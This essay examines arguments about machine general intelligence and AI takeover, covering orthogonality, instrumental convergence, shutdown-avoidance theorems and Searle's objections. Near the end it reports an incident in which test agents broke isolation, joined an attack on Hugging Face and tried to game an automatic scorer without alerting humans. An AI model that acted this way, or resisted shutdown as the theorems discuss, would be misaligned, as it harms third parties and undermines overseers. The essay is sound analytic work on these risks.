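Even a small error rate matters in a long task. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its mistakes. It will complete a 100-step task without an error only about 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will do so about 90% of the time. A person who makes as many mistakes can do much better by noticing and correcting them.

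Present models still fail at many tasks of this kind. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's newest model at the top of its general ranking in late October. But Gemini 4 Carbon scored 64% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 51% on FrontierCode, two tests in which a model programs on its own. The leading model on FrontierCode scored only 56%. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece by an AI engineer, cites tests by the firm Snorkel AI in which Claude Fable 5.1 failed because it lost valid work partway through a task, not because it ran out of budget.

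Models also still make things up. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best score on a test of factual recall that penalises invented answers was Gemini 4 Carbon's, at only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. An invented fact early in a long task can cause errors in all the later work that depends on it.

Landgrebe and Smith think code written by language models causes outages too often, and give Amazon's in March 2026 as an example. They add in a footnote that the models are very effective for programming if people carefully review the code. This matches the test results fairly well, since a system that completes half of its tasks is useful to people who can tell which half it completed, but risky for others.

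Landgrebe and Smith would expect these failures, but a technology that is still improving would also produce them. Researchers write harder tests when models master the old ones, so the latest test will usually include many tasks that models fail. If there were a permanent limit, success rates on the same kind of task would stop rising even as developers used better methods and more computing.

### Has general intelligence already arrived?

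In February 2026, half a year before Astra, four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, argued that some artificial systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Their comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), called the evidence clear.

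The four authors assume that people have general intelligence and that it comes in degrees. No person can speak every language or do every job, so it would be unfair to demand that of a machine. The best systems can do many of the intelligent things people do, in many fields, and the authors think Turing would have been satisfied. The web page *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) quotes their complaint about sceptical hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" and always predict failure at the next task.

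In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies that success on benchmarks doesn't entail general intelligence, because a benchmark tests particular abilities under controlled conditions. He accuses people who rely on benchmarks of confusing ever better approximations of intelligence with intelligence itself. If an approximation did everything that intelligence does, the distinction would matter to Searle but not to someone who wants to know what machines can do. But Marcus is right that good results under controlled conditions don't establish how a system will do elsewhere, and the failures on long tasks give his warning some support.

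*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that Chen and his colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. The difference matters because many people use "AGI" for a machine that matches or beats people at almost any mental task. A ten-year-old has general intelligence but couldn't do most adults' jobs. Chen and his colleagues have a good case that present systems are general in the way the ten-year-old is, but that doesn't make them AGI in the stronger sense.

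The debate intensified in September, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote after Astra's release that "AGI has arrived". The Entrepreneur piece contrasts this with the business professor Ethan Mollick's phrase "jagged AGI", for systems that surpass people at some things and are unreliable at others. It also quotes the view that a machine has AGI only when people can trust its output without checking. That standard is too high, since people's work is also checked, for example by newspaper editors and financial auditors.

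ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it doesn't claim that Astra meets this definition. The standard is useful because it concerns learning, so a system that knows a great deal could still fail it. Landgrebe and Smith say that something close to this ability is impossible. On the evidence so far, present systems handle a much wider range of unfamiliar tasks than Landgrebe and Smith's argument suggests, but nobody has shown that these systems can learn whatever people can.

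### What a fair test of impossibility would need

Landgrebe and Smith propose tests on continually replaced data that developers have never seen and nobody can optimise for. Epoch AI already does part of this. If someone solves an Erdős problem before a later model's training data ends, Epoch AI can exclude that problem and compare all models on the rest. But Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about open-ended situations, so a test of it would also have to take place in one. For example, a machine might run a small shop for a year. Nobody would have to invent surprises, because suppliers would go bankrupt, customers would make odd requests and the law might change.

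Some people would have to run similar shops with the same money and information. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a machine had failed because of its own limits or because it was a bad year for business. The organisers should fix the budget and the number of attempts beforehand and publish every result, since the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. They should also test the machine with the memory and tools it would normally use, and report separately how it does without them.

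Landgrebe and Smith need to say in advance what result would prove them wrong. Otherwise they could respond to any success by saying that the situation must have been more regular than it looked. They come close when they claim that nobody can model even a foraging parrot. A robot that foraged as well as a parrot in places its makers had never seen would refute that claim, though it would still be far from general intelligence.

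Failure would be harder to interpret, because they claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence, and a test covers only the machines tested. In March 2026 someone could have cited scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence of a permanent limit, but by September this would have looked like a mistake. Repeated failure would be much better evidence if it continued for years, with new kinds of machine, while people kept succeeding at the same tasks.

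## What the takeover argument assumes about minds and goals

A machine might learn anything a person can and still do only what its owners ask, so people who fear a takeover have to add premises about the machine's goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve and protect themselves and to acquire resources, unless someone deliberately counteracted these tendencies. In 2010 David Chalmers examined the idea that machines as intelligent as people would design better machines, which would in turn design even better ones. Nick Bostrom added an account of how intelligence relates to goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which he developed in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the most pessimistic version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they stress that engineers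 train modern AI systems without choosing what goes on inside them.

These writers don't all use the same premises, but their arguments fit together. The right-hand column shows whether each premise requires the mind to be computation, requires only that machines behave capably, or requires neither.

| | Premise | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People will build machines far more capable than themselves at planning, persuasion, science and engineering. | Capable behaviour |
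| 2 | Some of these machines will steer events towards a final goal. | Capable behaviour |
| 3 | More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. | Neither |
| 4 | Developers cannot reliably give a machine the final goal they intend. | Neither |
| 5 | With most final goals, a capable machine would do better by staying in operation, keeping its goal and gaining resources, so it would try to do these things. | Capable behaviour |
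| 6 | If people got in its way, such a machine could overcome them. | Capable behaviour |

If all six are true, some machine will probably have both a reason to take control from people and the ability to do it.

None of the premises requires the mind to be computation. The computational theory is one reason to believe premise 1, because if the theory is true, a computer could in principle run whatever program the brain runs. But people can also believe premise 1 because of what machines already do. Chalmers noted that his argument didn't require an intelligent machine to be a computational system.

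Bostrom also explicitly set aside questions of consciousness and understanding. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote his definition of superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field, which leaves open whether it has experiences. They also quote an endnote in which he disagrees with Searle about whether a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something, but calls the question irrelevant to his book. Searle's claim that computers have no motives bears on premise 2, though as stated here that premise concerns only what machines do.

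### Any goal at any level of intelligence

Premise 3 is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that how intelligent an agent is puts hardly any limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. A very intelligent machine could therefore have counting grains of sand or making paperclips as its only final goal. Bostrom says only that "more or less" any goal is possible, which Müller and Cannon take to exclude paradoxical cases, such as a very intelligent machine whose goal is to become stupid.

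Bostrom's main reason is that intelligence, by which he roughly means skill at finding means to ends, can serve any end. A route planner uses the same search whether the driver is going to a hospital or to a bank robbery. AIXI, the ideal agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, is a more general example because its formula doesn't favour any source of reward over another.

Another reason is that people's motives have a particular history. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes Bostrom's observation that members of an intelligent social species might show loyalty to their group, resent free-riders and care about their reputation. An artificial mind without that history needn't have any of these motives.

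Someone might object that a very intelligent machine would work out what is right and change its behavior as a result. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. This would answer the objection, but Bostrom says he doesn't need Hume to be right. According to the blog commentary *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014), he can appeal to the possibility of final goals so stable and overwhelming that nothing would displace them.

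These are good reasons to think such a machine is possible, but it may still be too unlikely to plan for. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the thesis as a claim about what is possible and then use it as a claim about what is likely. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks it fair to suspect that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some other goal of the many possible.

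So the argument depends heavily on premise 4, that developers can't reliably give a machine the goal they intend. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it by comparing training with natural selection. Selection gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar supplied energy, and people now buy sweeteners that supply almost none. Similarly, a machine trained to get high ratings from its users might pursue the ratings themselves, and flatter people instead of helping them. Gallow's suspicion is compatible with this, because a goal can be close to the intended one and still be wrong. How far off the goal would usually be, and whether developers would notice in time, are questions about training, and orthogonality doesn't imply an answer to either.

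### One word, two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept that machines could become superintelligent and escape human control. They also accept the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. But they think an argument that combines the two claims is invalid, because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first claim it means general intelligence, like a person's but greater, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

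Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout does not repair the argument, whichever meaning is used. If the word always means general intelligence, it is no longer plausible that a highly intelligent machine could have any goal. A woman brought up to count grains of sand could ask herself whether this was worth doing, and stop. A machine with more general intelligence than hers should be able to do the same.

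Now suppose that "intelligence" always means instrumental intelligence. A chess program finds excellent moves but processes only what happens on the board. It becomes a threat only if it can reason about the world beyond the board and work out, for instance, that it can't win if it is turned off. Müller and Cannon regard this ability as a mark of general intelligence. It seems arbitrary to them to assume that a machine could work out that robbing a bank would help it win, by letting it bribe its opponent, but could never work out that some things are more important than winning.

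The mathematician Häggström (2021) gives the best reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but it would have to judge any alternative by its present goal. If a machine that maximises paperclips considers switching to preserving ecosystems, it will compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and it will nearly always keep its present goal.

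Häggström allows for exceptions in which a machine would change its goal. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless a paperclip-maximizing machine switched goals, and promise to make 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The paperclip maximizer would then switch, because switching would result in more paperclips.

He also answers the charge of arbitrariness by distinguishing between considering a claim and concluding that it is true. Greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "bad for winning at Go", then a Go machine is right to reject the claim "killing all humans is bad, other things being equal", because the killing makes no difference to its goal when the number of wins is held fixed.

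This reply fails if "bad" has an objective meaning that binds every rational agent. Häggström concedes this, but he notes that three contested claims would have to be true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Even then, people might not be safe, because if the true morality required producing as much pleasure as possible, a machine might replace human beings with matter arranged to feel more pleasure per kilogram.

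I think Häggström shows that "intelligence" can keep one meaning throughout the takeover argument, as long as instrumental intelligence includes thinking about anything that bears on the goal. He doesn't show that real machines would have a fixed final goal to judge by. People sometimes change their deepest aims without consulting a higher one. Häggström attributes this to our confusion about what our final goals are, but a trained neural network might have the same confusion.

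There is also a dispute about whether rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it doesn't. An agent is irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, but an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing in this way. One reply, quoted on the LessWrong page for *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, is that developers may well build machines that maximise

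E[Σ<sub>t</sub> V<sub>t₀</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>)]

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at a future time t, and V<sub>t₀</sub> is the value the agent puts on that state now. People judge the future in roughly this way. A father would refuse a drug that would make him stop caring about his children, even though he wouldn't mind once he had taken it. The reply seems right to me, but it replaces a claim about all rational agents with a prediction about the ones people will build.

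### Different goals, similar means

Premise 5 is the thesis of instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't do so if it is "dead", so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The same is true if it has to fetch tea or prove theorems. Bostrom lists five means that would help with a wide range of final goals: surviving, keeping the same final goal, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

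Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this into a theorem. A simple case shows the idea. A machine can let its operators shut it down, which leads to a single outcome, Off. Or it can keep running, and it can then choose between three outcomes, A, B and C. We don't know its goal, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, for example any number between 0 and 1. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome has the same chance of being the best. So:

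P(Off is best) = 1/4

P(A, B or C is best) = 3/4

If all we know about the machine's goal is how we drew the values, we should expect staying on to be its best option three times in four. If staying on kept 99 outcomes open, it would be the best option 99 times in 100.

The theorem doesn't depend on this way of drawing values. Any four different values, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Off gets the highest value in six of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the remaining eighteen. Turner and colleagues count goals in this way, by shuffling the same rewards among different states. They prove that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many of the shuffled goals favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The result also requires some further conditions, such as that neither set overlaps with the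 remaining outcomes.

They also define how much power an agent has in a state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

- R is a reward function, which gives each state a number. The expectation E is over the reward functions the agent might have.
- V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is how much each step counts compared with the one before.
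- R(s) is the reward for being in s already. The formula subtracts it because the agent can't do anything about it.
- The fraction (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step.

If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the machine's power once it is off is 0.5, since the only reward it can get is Off's, which averages 0.5. Before it chooses between A, B and C, its power is 0.75, the average value of the best of three draws. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many different goals, and gaining it doesn't have to leave anyone else with less.

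Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise their average reward tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most ways of assigning rewards to the outcomes therefore favour staying alive, including ways that are nothing like the game's usual scoring.

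The theorem applies to agents that always act optimally in finite environments they can observe completely, and real trained systems rarely act optimally. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" cautions that the theorem does not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. The paper also shows that gaining power can be a detour. For example, a short road might lead to two towns, and a long road to the same two towns and a third. If each town is equally likely to be the best one and delay reduces the reward, the long road keeps more options open but is the right choice only one time in three.

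Elstner concedes online that the theorems are about choosing from a collection of agents and don't show that a particular agent is likely to seek power. But he points to later work by Victoria Krakovna that extends them towards trained agents.

### Gallow's weaker biases

The figure of three in four depends on treating all outcomes alike. If developers trained the machine to value shutdown most whenever its operators asked for it, and this worked nine times in ten, staying on would be best only one time in ten. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

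Gallow sets this problem aside and asks what would follow if goals were random. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires. In any single decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of two actions. This is consistent with the result about shutdown, where the machine is more likely to prefer staying on because it can choose later among A, B and C. If it had no say in which of them came about, its chance of preferring to stay on would be only one half.

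Gallow finds three biases in Sia's decisions:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance.
- Sia is more likely to choose actions that allow more choices later. This agrees with the shutdown example.
- Sia is more likely to keep its desires than to change them, at least in many simple cases.

For the last of these, suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. There are three possible results: keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, or changing them and getting *a*. If each is equally likely to be the one Sia values most, there is a two-in-three chance that keeping its desires is best.

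He finds no general bias towards resources, technology or survival. In his example game, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so Sia is more likely to play if its desires are random, despite a one-in-six chance of dying. A bias towards having more choices is therefore different from a bias towards staying alive.

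Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth trying to get. Being a billionaire would be useful to him, but he isn't trying to become one, because trying would take time and might fail. An agent that only wants to deliver a pint of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to build an army first. Even if random desires make Sia more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, both might be very unlikely. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

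A defender of the takeover argument can reply that nobody will build machines with random goals. Companies want systems that earn money, win contracts or make discoveries over many years, and more resources help with nearly all of these. This reply makes premise 5 more plausible for such machines than Gallow's result does for Sia, but the defender must give up the claim that machines would be dangerous whatever their goals. If commercial pressure can lead to dangerous goals, developers might also be able to instil safe ones, for example by training machines to do limited tasks and then stop.

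### Thorstad and the step to catastrophe

Even a machine that seeks more power may not seek enough to disempower humanity. Similarly, a delivery company does better with more vans and a bigger warehouse, but it doesn't follow that the company would do well to overthrow the government. Thorstad (2026) describes this gap in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that the takeover argument needs a strong version of instrumental convergence and that none of the leading defences establishes it. He had earlier raised five challenges to the leading theorems on the subject in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024).

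*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* also discusses what it means to "promote" a goal. On one view, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving that goal more likely. Controlling a country's roads might make it very slightly more likely that the milk arrives, but that is too small a gain to make a coup worth the trouble. The paper gives reasons to doubt that this view, or a rival one based on how well an action fits the goal, can support the dangerous form of convergence.

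The usual reply is that people and companies stay within limits because rivals, police and voters can stop them. A machine that nobody could stop might have no reason to pass up even a small advantage. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that a superintelligence would face low costs means assuming something about its desires. He is right about costs such as lost time, but the risk of getting caught also depends on how capable the agent is. A burglar who can open any lock without leaving a trace is less likely to be caught than a clumsy one, whatever either plans to do with the money.

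This makes the step to catastrophe more plausible for very capable machines with large, open-ended goals, but only slightly more plausible for the agent with the milk. It also relies on premise 6, that people couldn't stop the machine. Turner and colleagues say that they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power tend to disempower others.

People can also take the danger seriously without accepting that catastrophe is the default. Häggström puts the chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale within a century at roughly 10%. People would not board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, even though it would probably land safely. Thorstad and Gallow have a good case against confident predictions of doom, but they would need further arguments to show that the risk is small enough to ignore.

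### If the mind is not computation

Rejecting the computational theory of mind answers the takeover argument only if the reason for rejecting the theory also implies a limit on what machines can do or pursue. Searle's argument that programs understand nothing implies no limit on what they can do, and Lerchner's claim that no program can produce experience is compatible with all six premises.

Penrose's view would count against premise 1, that people will build machines far more capable than themselves, if the non-computable physics he looks for gave people abilities that mattered outside mathematics. Even then, it would apply only to computers, and engineers might build a machine that used the same physics. Jaeger's account of goals counts against premise 2, that machines will steer events towards a final goal. But he allows that a machine can have purposes its makers gave it, and such a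 purpose is enough to give the coffee-fetching robot a reason to stay switched on.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument would defeat premise 1. But their reason is that nobody can obtain the necessary models, and that obstacle would be just as great if the brain were a computer whose program nobody could discover. Van Rooij and her colleagues find it useful to think of the mind as computation, yet they also deny that machine learning could produce a human-like mind.

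Accepting the computational theory doesn't commit anyone to the takeover argument either. A computationalist could agree with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligent machine would question its goals, or with Gallow and Thorstad that existing arguments for instrumental convergence are too weak to support a prediction of catastrophe.

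## Whether a machine must really want something to be dangerous

The takeover argument assumes that some machines will steer events towards a goal, and many people doubt that anything can do this without wanting something. In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that machines might pursue the purposes people gave them in ways nobody could stop in time. Arthur Samuel, who had written a draughts-playing program at IBM, replied in the same journal that September that machines have no will of their own.

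### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used draughts programs to explain how a machine can surpass its maker. The simplest kind scores each possible move by adding up fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also goes through past games and adjusts the weights to favour what led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, who could still switch it off but could no longer foresee its tactics.

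That does no harm in draughts, but Wiener expected trouble where a machine works faster than people can follow and has a badly chosen purpose. If a bottle factory's program maximizes output, unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If engineers use war games to train a machine for nuclear war, and the rules for winning don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points while the country is destroyed. Wiener wrote that if people can't step in once a machine has started, they "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

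Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* excerpts the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Its apparent intentions, he argued, are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

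Wiener had rejected the claim that nothing new comes out of a machine, but he could have accepted that a machine has no will. The bottle factory has no purpose except its owner's, yet it ruins him. The subsidiary intentions Samuel described are close to what Bostrom later called instrumental goals, such as the coffee-fetching robot's aim of staying switched on. So Samuel gave a reason not to expect a machine to turn on people out of spite, but his argument doesn't justify trusting it to carry out an order in a way its owner would approve of.

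His reply also depends on the programmer having specified the rules. Samuel had at least chosen the factors that his program weighed. Nobody writes such a list for a modern neural network, so it is much less clear whose intentions its behaviour expresses. In later comments on Wiener's papers, Samuel praised an earlier one, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, as level-headed, but called Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation an "obsession".

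### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace had made a similar point in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing answered Lovelace in 1950 by saying that machines often took him by surprise, because he hadn't worked out in advance everything that would follow from his instructions. People who think machines can't surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. The halting problem shows that this is false, since a programmer can write every rule in a program and still not know whether it will ever stop. Turing also suggested building a machine that learns as a child does, and expected that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

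Lovelace was right that a computer follows its program. But "what we ordered" can mean either the instructions people gave or the result they had in mind, and people would be safe only if the machine delivered the second. Wilks (2019) quotes Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" Turing mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments to keep machines subservient. Wiener worried that people might not know when to do so until it was too late.

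### Searle's case against Bostrom

In October 2014 Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the New York Review of Books. He wanted to reassure readers that they needn't fear computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us", a phrase quoted in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He built on the conclusion he had drawn from the Chinese room, and the argument runs roughly like this:

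1. A computer that merely runs a program is not conscious.
2. Only something conscious can have a real motive.
3. So a superintelligent computer would have no real motive, malicious or otherwise.
4. So superintelligent computers will not set out to destroy people.

In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine says the remaining danger is that people might misuse computers, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions.

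If we accept the first two steps, whether the fourth follows depends on what "set out to" means. If it means forming a conscious intention, the fourth step follows, but that isn't reassuring, because a machine might destroy people without consciously intending to. If it means acting in a way that is organised around some result and destroys people along the way, the fourth step doesn't follow. Searle needs a further premise, that a machine without real motives can't behave like that.

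He can't easily supply it, because he had told Almond that a machine could in principle behave exactly like a human being and have no mental life. Some human beings have organised their lives around seizing power, so by his own account a machine without a mind could in principle behave the same way.

In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) quotes Searle's admission that nobody needs to care whether a computer is conscious if it can fly planes and drive cars. Searle thought a malicious superintelligence was different because its malice would have to be real. Hibbard replied that the danger lies in what a machine does. Google, for example, had gone to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe even though it didn't think the cars might be malicious.

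The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 illustrate Hibbard's point better than the cars do. Faulty sensor readings led an automatic system to push each plane's nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it, and 346 people died. The system worked against the pilots without any malice.

Searle could say that this was a malfunction, and that he never denied that machines malfunction. But Hibbard also worried about machines that work well. A machine trained to win people's approval might learn to modify the people so that they approved of whatever it did. He added that people competing with one another through such machines would be careless about the risks.

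Hibbard is less fair to Searle on one point. He says Searle had things backwards in writing that if the inner processes are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Searle was writing about making an artificial brain that does what real brains do, and for that project it makes sense to care more about the processes than about the behaviour. The mistake is to apply this standard to a question about safety.

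Bostrom had not predicted malice in any case. In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, complained that Searle's review scarcely touched Bostrom's ideas, but credited Searle with drawing out ambiguities in how people talk about minds. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) traces the mix-up to people commonly confusing consciousness with intelligence. He defines existential risk from AI as the threat from a system with the ability and the objective, direct or indirect, to eradicate humanity. This definition doesn't require consciousness, but it does require an objective, so we still need to know what it takes for a machine to have one.

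### Three accounts of having a goal

On Searle's account, having a goal means consciously wanting something, so a woman who wants a glass of water has a goal, but the pump that delivers water to her tap does not.

A less demanding account of wanting requires only an internal state that represents an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. We can test for such a state without knowing whether the system feels anything. One test is to block the usual route to the outcome and see whether the system finds another. A second is to change the state and see whether the system pursues a different outcome.

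The philosopher Daniel Dennett required even less for a thing to count as wanting something. He pointed out that people can predict what an alarm clock will do from its design, without knowing its physics. For more complicated things, it often works better to take what he called the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that if this works reliably, the thing has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact about whether it *really* has them.

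The accounts give different verdicts on different machines:

| | Conscious desire | Steering state | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Only just | Works, but adds nothing |
| Chess program | Almost certainly not | Yes, for results on the board | Works, and an opponent needs it |
| Language-model agent | Disputed, and most likely not | Probably, but hard to locate | Often works, but can mislead |

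A thermostat set to 20 °C turns the heating on at 18 °C and keeps it on for longer if someone opens a window. Its setting represents an outcome and guides what it does, so it barely qualifies as having a steering state. But it can only control the heating, so it will never shut the window. We can say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it to be warmer, but this doesn't help anyone who already knows how thermostats work predict what it will do.

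A chess program compares thousands of possible positions and chooses moves that lead towards the ones it scores highest. If its opponent blocks one attack, it finds another. Dennett's intentional stance lets a human player who leaves her queen undefended predict that the program will take it, even if she knows nothing about its code.

Someone taking the stance can also attribute a goal that no internal state represents. Dennett told of a programmer who criticised a rival's chess program by saying it thought it should get its queen out early. This described the program's play well, but nothing in the program corresponded to such a thought. The tendency came from many other calculations. So we can't infer from a successful prediction alone what is going on inside a machine, or whether the pattern will continue when conditions change.

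As Müller and Cannon pointed out, a chess program is no threat while it processes only what happens on the board. The danger of a steering state depends on how much of the world it covers and how many ways the machine has to act on it.

A language-model agent covers much more. It consists of a language model and a program that runs the model repeatedly, lets it use tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back to it. If someone asks the agent to fix a software fault and its first attempt fails, it tries something else. If the instruction changes, the agent works towards a different result. The instruction therefore largely serves as a steering state. But training also gives the model tendencies that aren't written down anywhere, so researchers have to infer them from its behaviour or from patterns of activity inside the network.

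The steering-state account is the most useful of the three for assessing danger because it gives a reason to expect a system to work around obstacles, including people who try to stop it. Whether the machine also has a conscious desire matters a great deal for how people ought to treat it, but this changes the prediction only if the desire affects the machine's behaviour.

### What agents pursued in the Hugging Face incident

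In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research to study what the agents had done and why.

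The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave the explanation current in the first weeks, that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. The investigators came to a slightly different view. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to be after information about the automatic scorer, so that they could get it to pass them on tasks they couldn't solve. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and at the reasoning they had written out as they worked:

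- 97 showed an interest in the scorer.
- 89 showed an interest in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts.
- 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials.
- 21 showed an interest in helping the other agents.

Most agents had several of these reasons. The scorer seemed to be the main reason for about 60 agents, but an AI model did the sorting, and the investigators didn't have time to check it carefully.

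The agents' behavior after making contact is more informative than the counts. Within hours, they had found a way to produce answers that would have passed. They kept looking for something better because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got the answers. This belief was false, since OpenAI had never switched on such a check. We can therefore explain their continued effort only by mentioning how they represented the scorer and what result they were trying to get from it. Both the steering-state account and the intentional stance would lead us to expect this from a system with a goal.

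Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under what it considered false pretences. None of them alerted a human. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. When they tried to hide what they had done, they did so mostly to fool the scorer.

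Nothing in these findings suggests that any agent bore Hugging Face ill will. The agents were looking for clues and thought the company might have some. Searle would probably be right to say that the incident involved no malicious motive, but the agents still got into the company's private records. His argument overlooks that a machine can harm people while pursuing something else, and this incident is a small, real example.

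The incident is not good evidence that the agents were conscious either. In an interview about it, *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (Nautilus, 2026), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith said that such systems can be "cognitively extraordinary, without having the beginnings of an inner life". He thinks consciousness needs something like a nervous system, including the large-scale electrical rhythms that an EEG picks up. He also distinguishes having a point of view from feeling anything. A plant that responds to water on one side and sunlight on the other has a point of view in his sense, but perhaps no experience. If he is right, people can't judge how conscious a machine is by how much it can do, or assume it is harmless because it isn't conscious.

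### The risk of reading in intentions

Researchers have been wrong about other minds before. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on "scheming" by AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want. They think AI might scheme one day, and that weak research makes it harder to find out whether it does.

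A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers noted down feats like this without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then filmed his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found from the videos that trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking for an orange, in no particular order.

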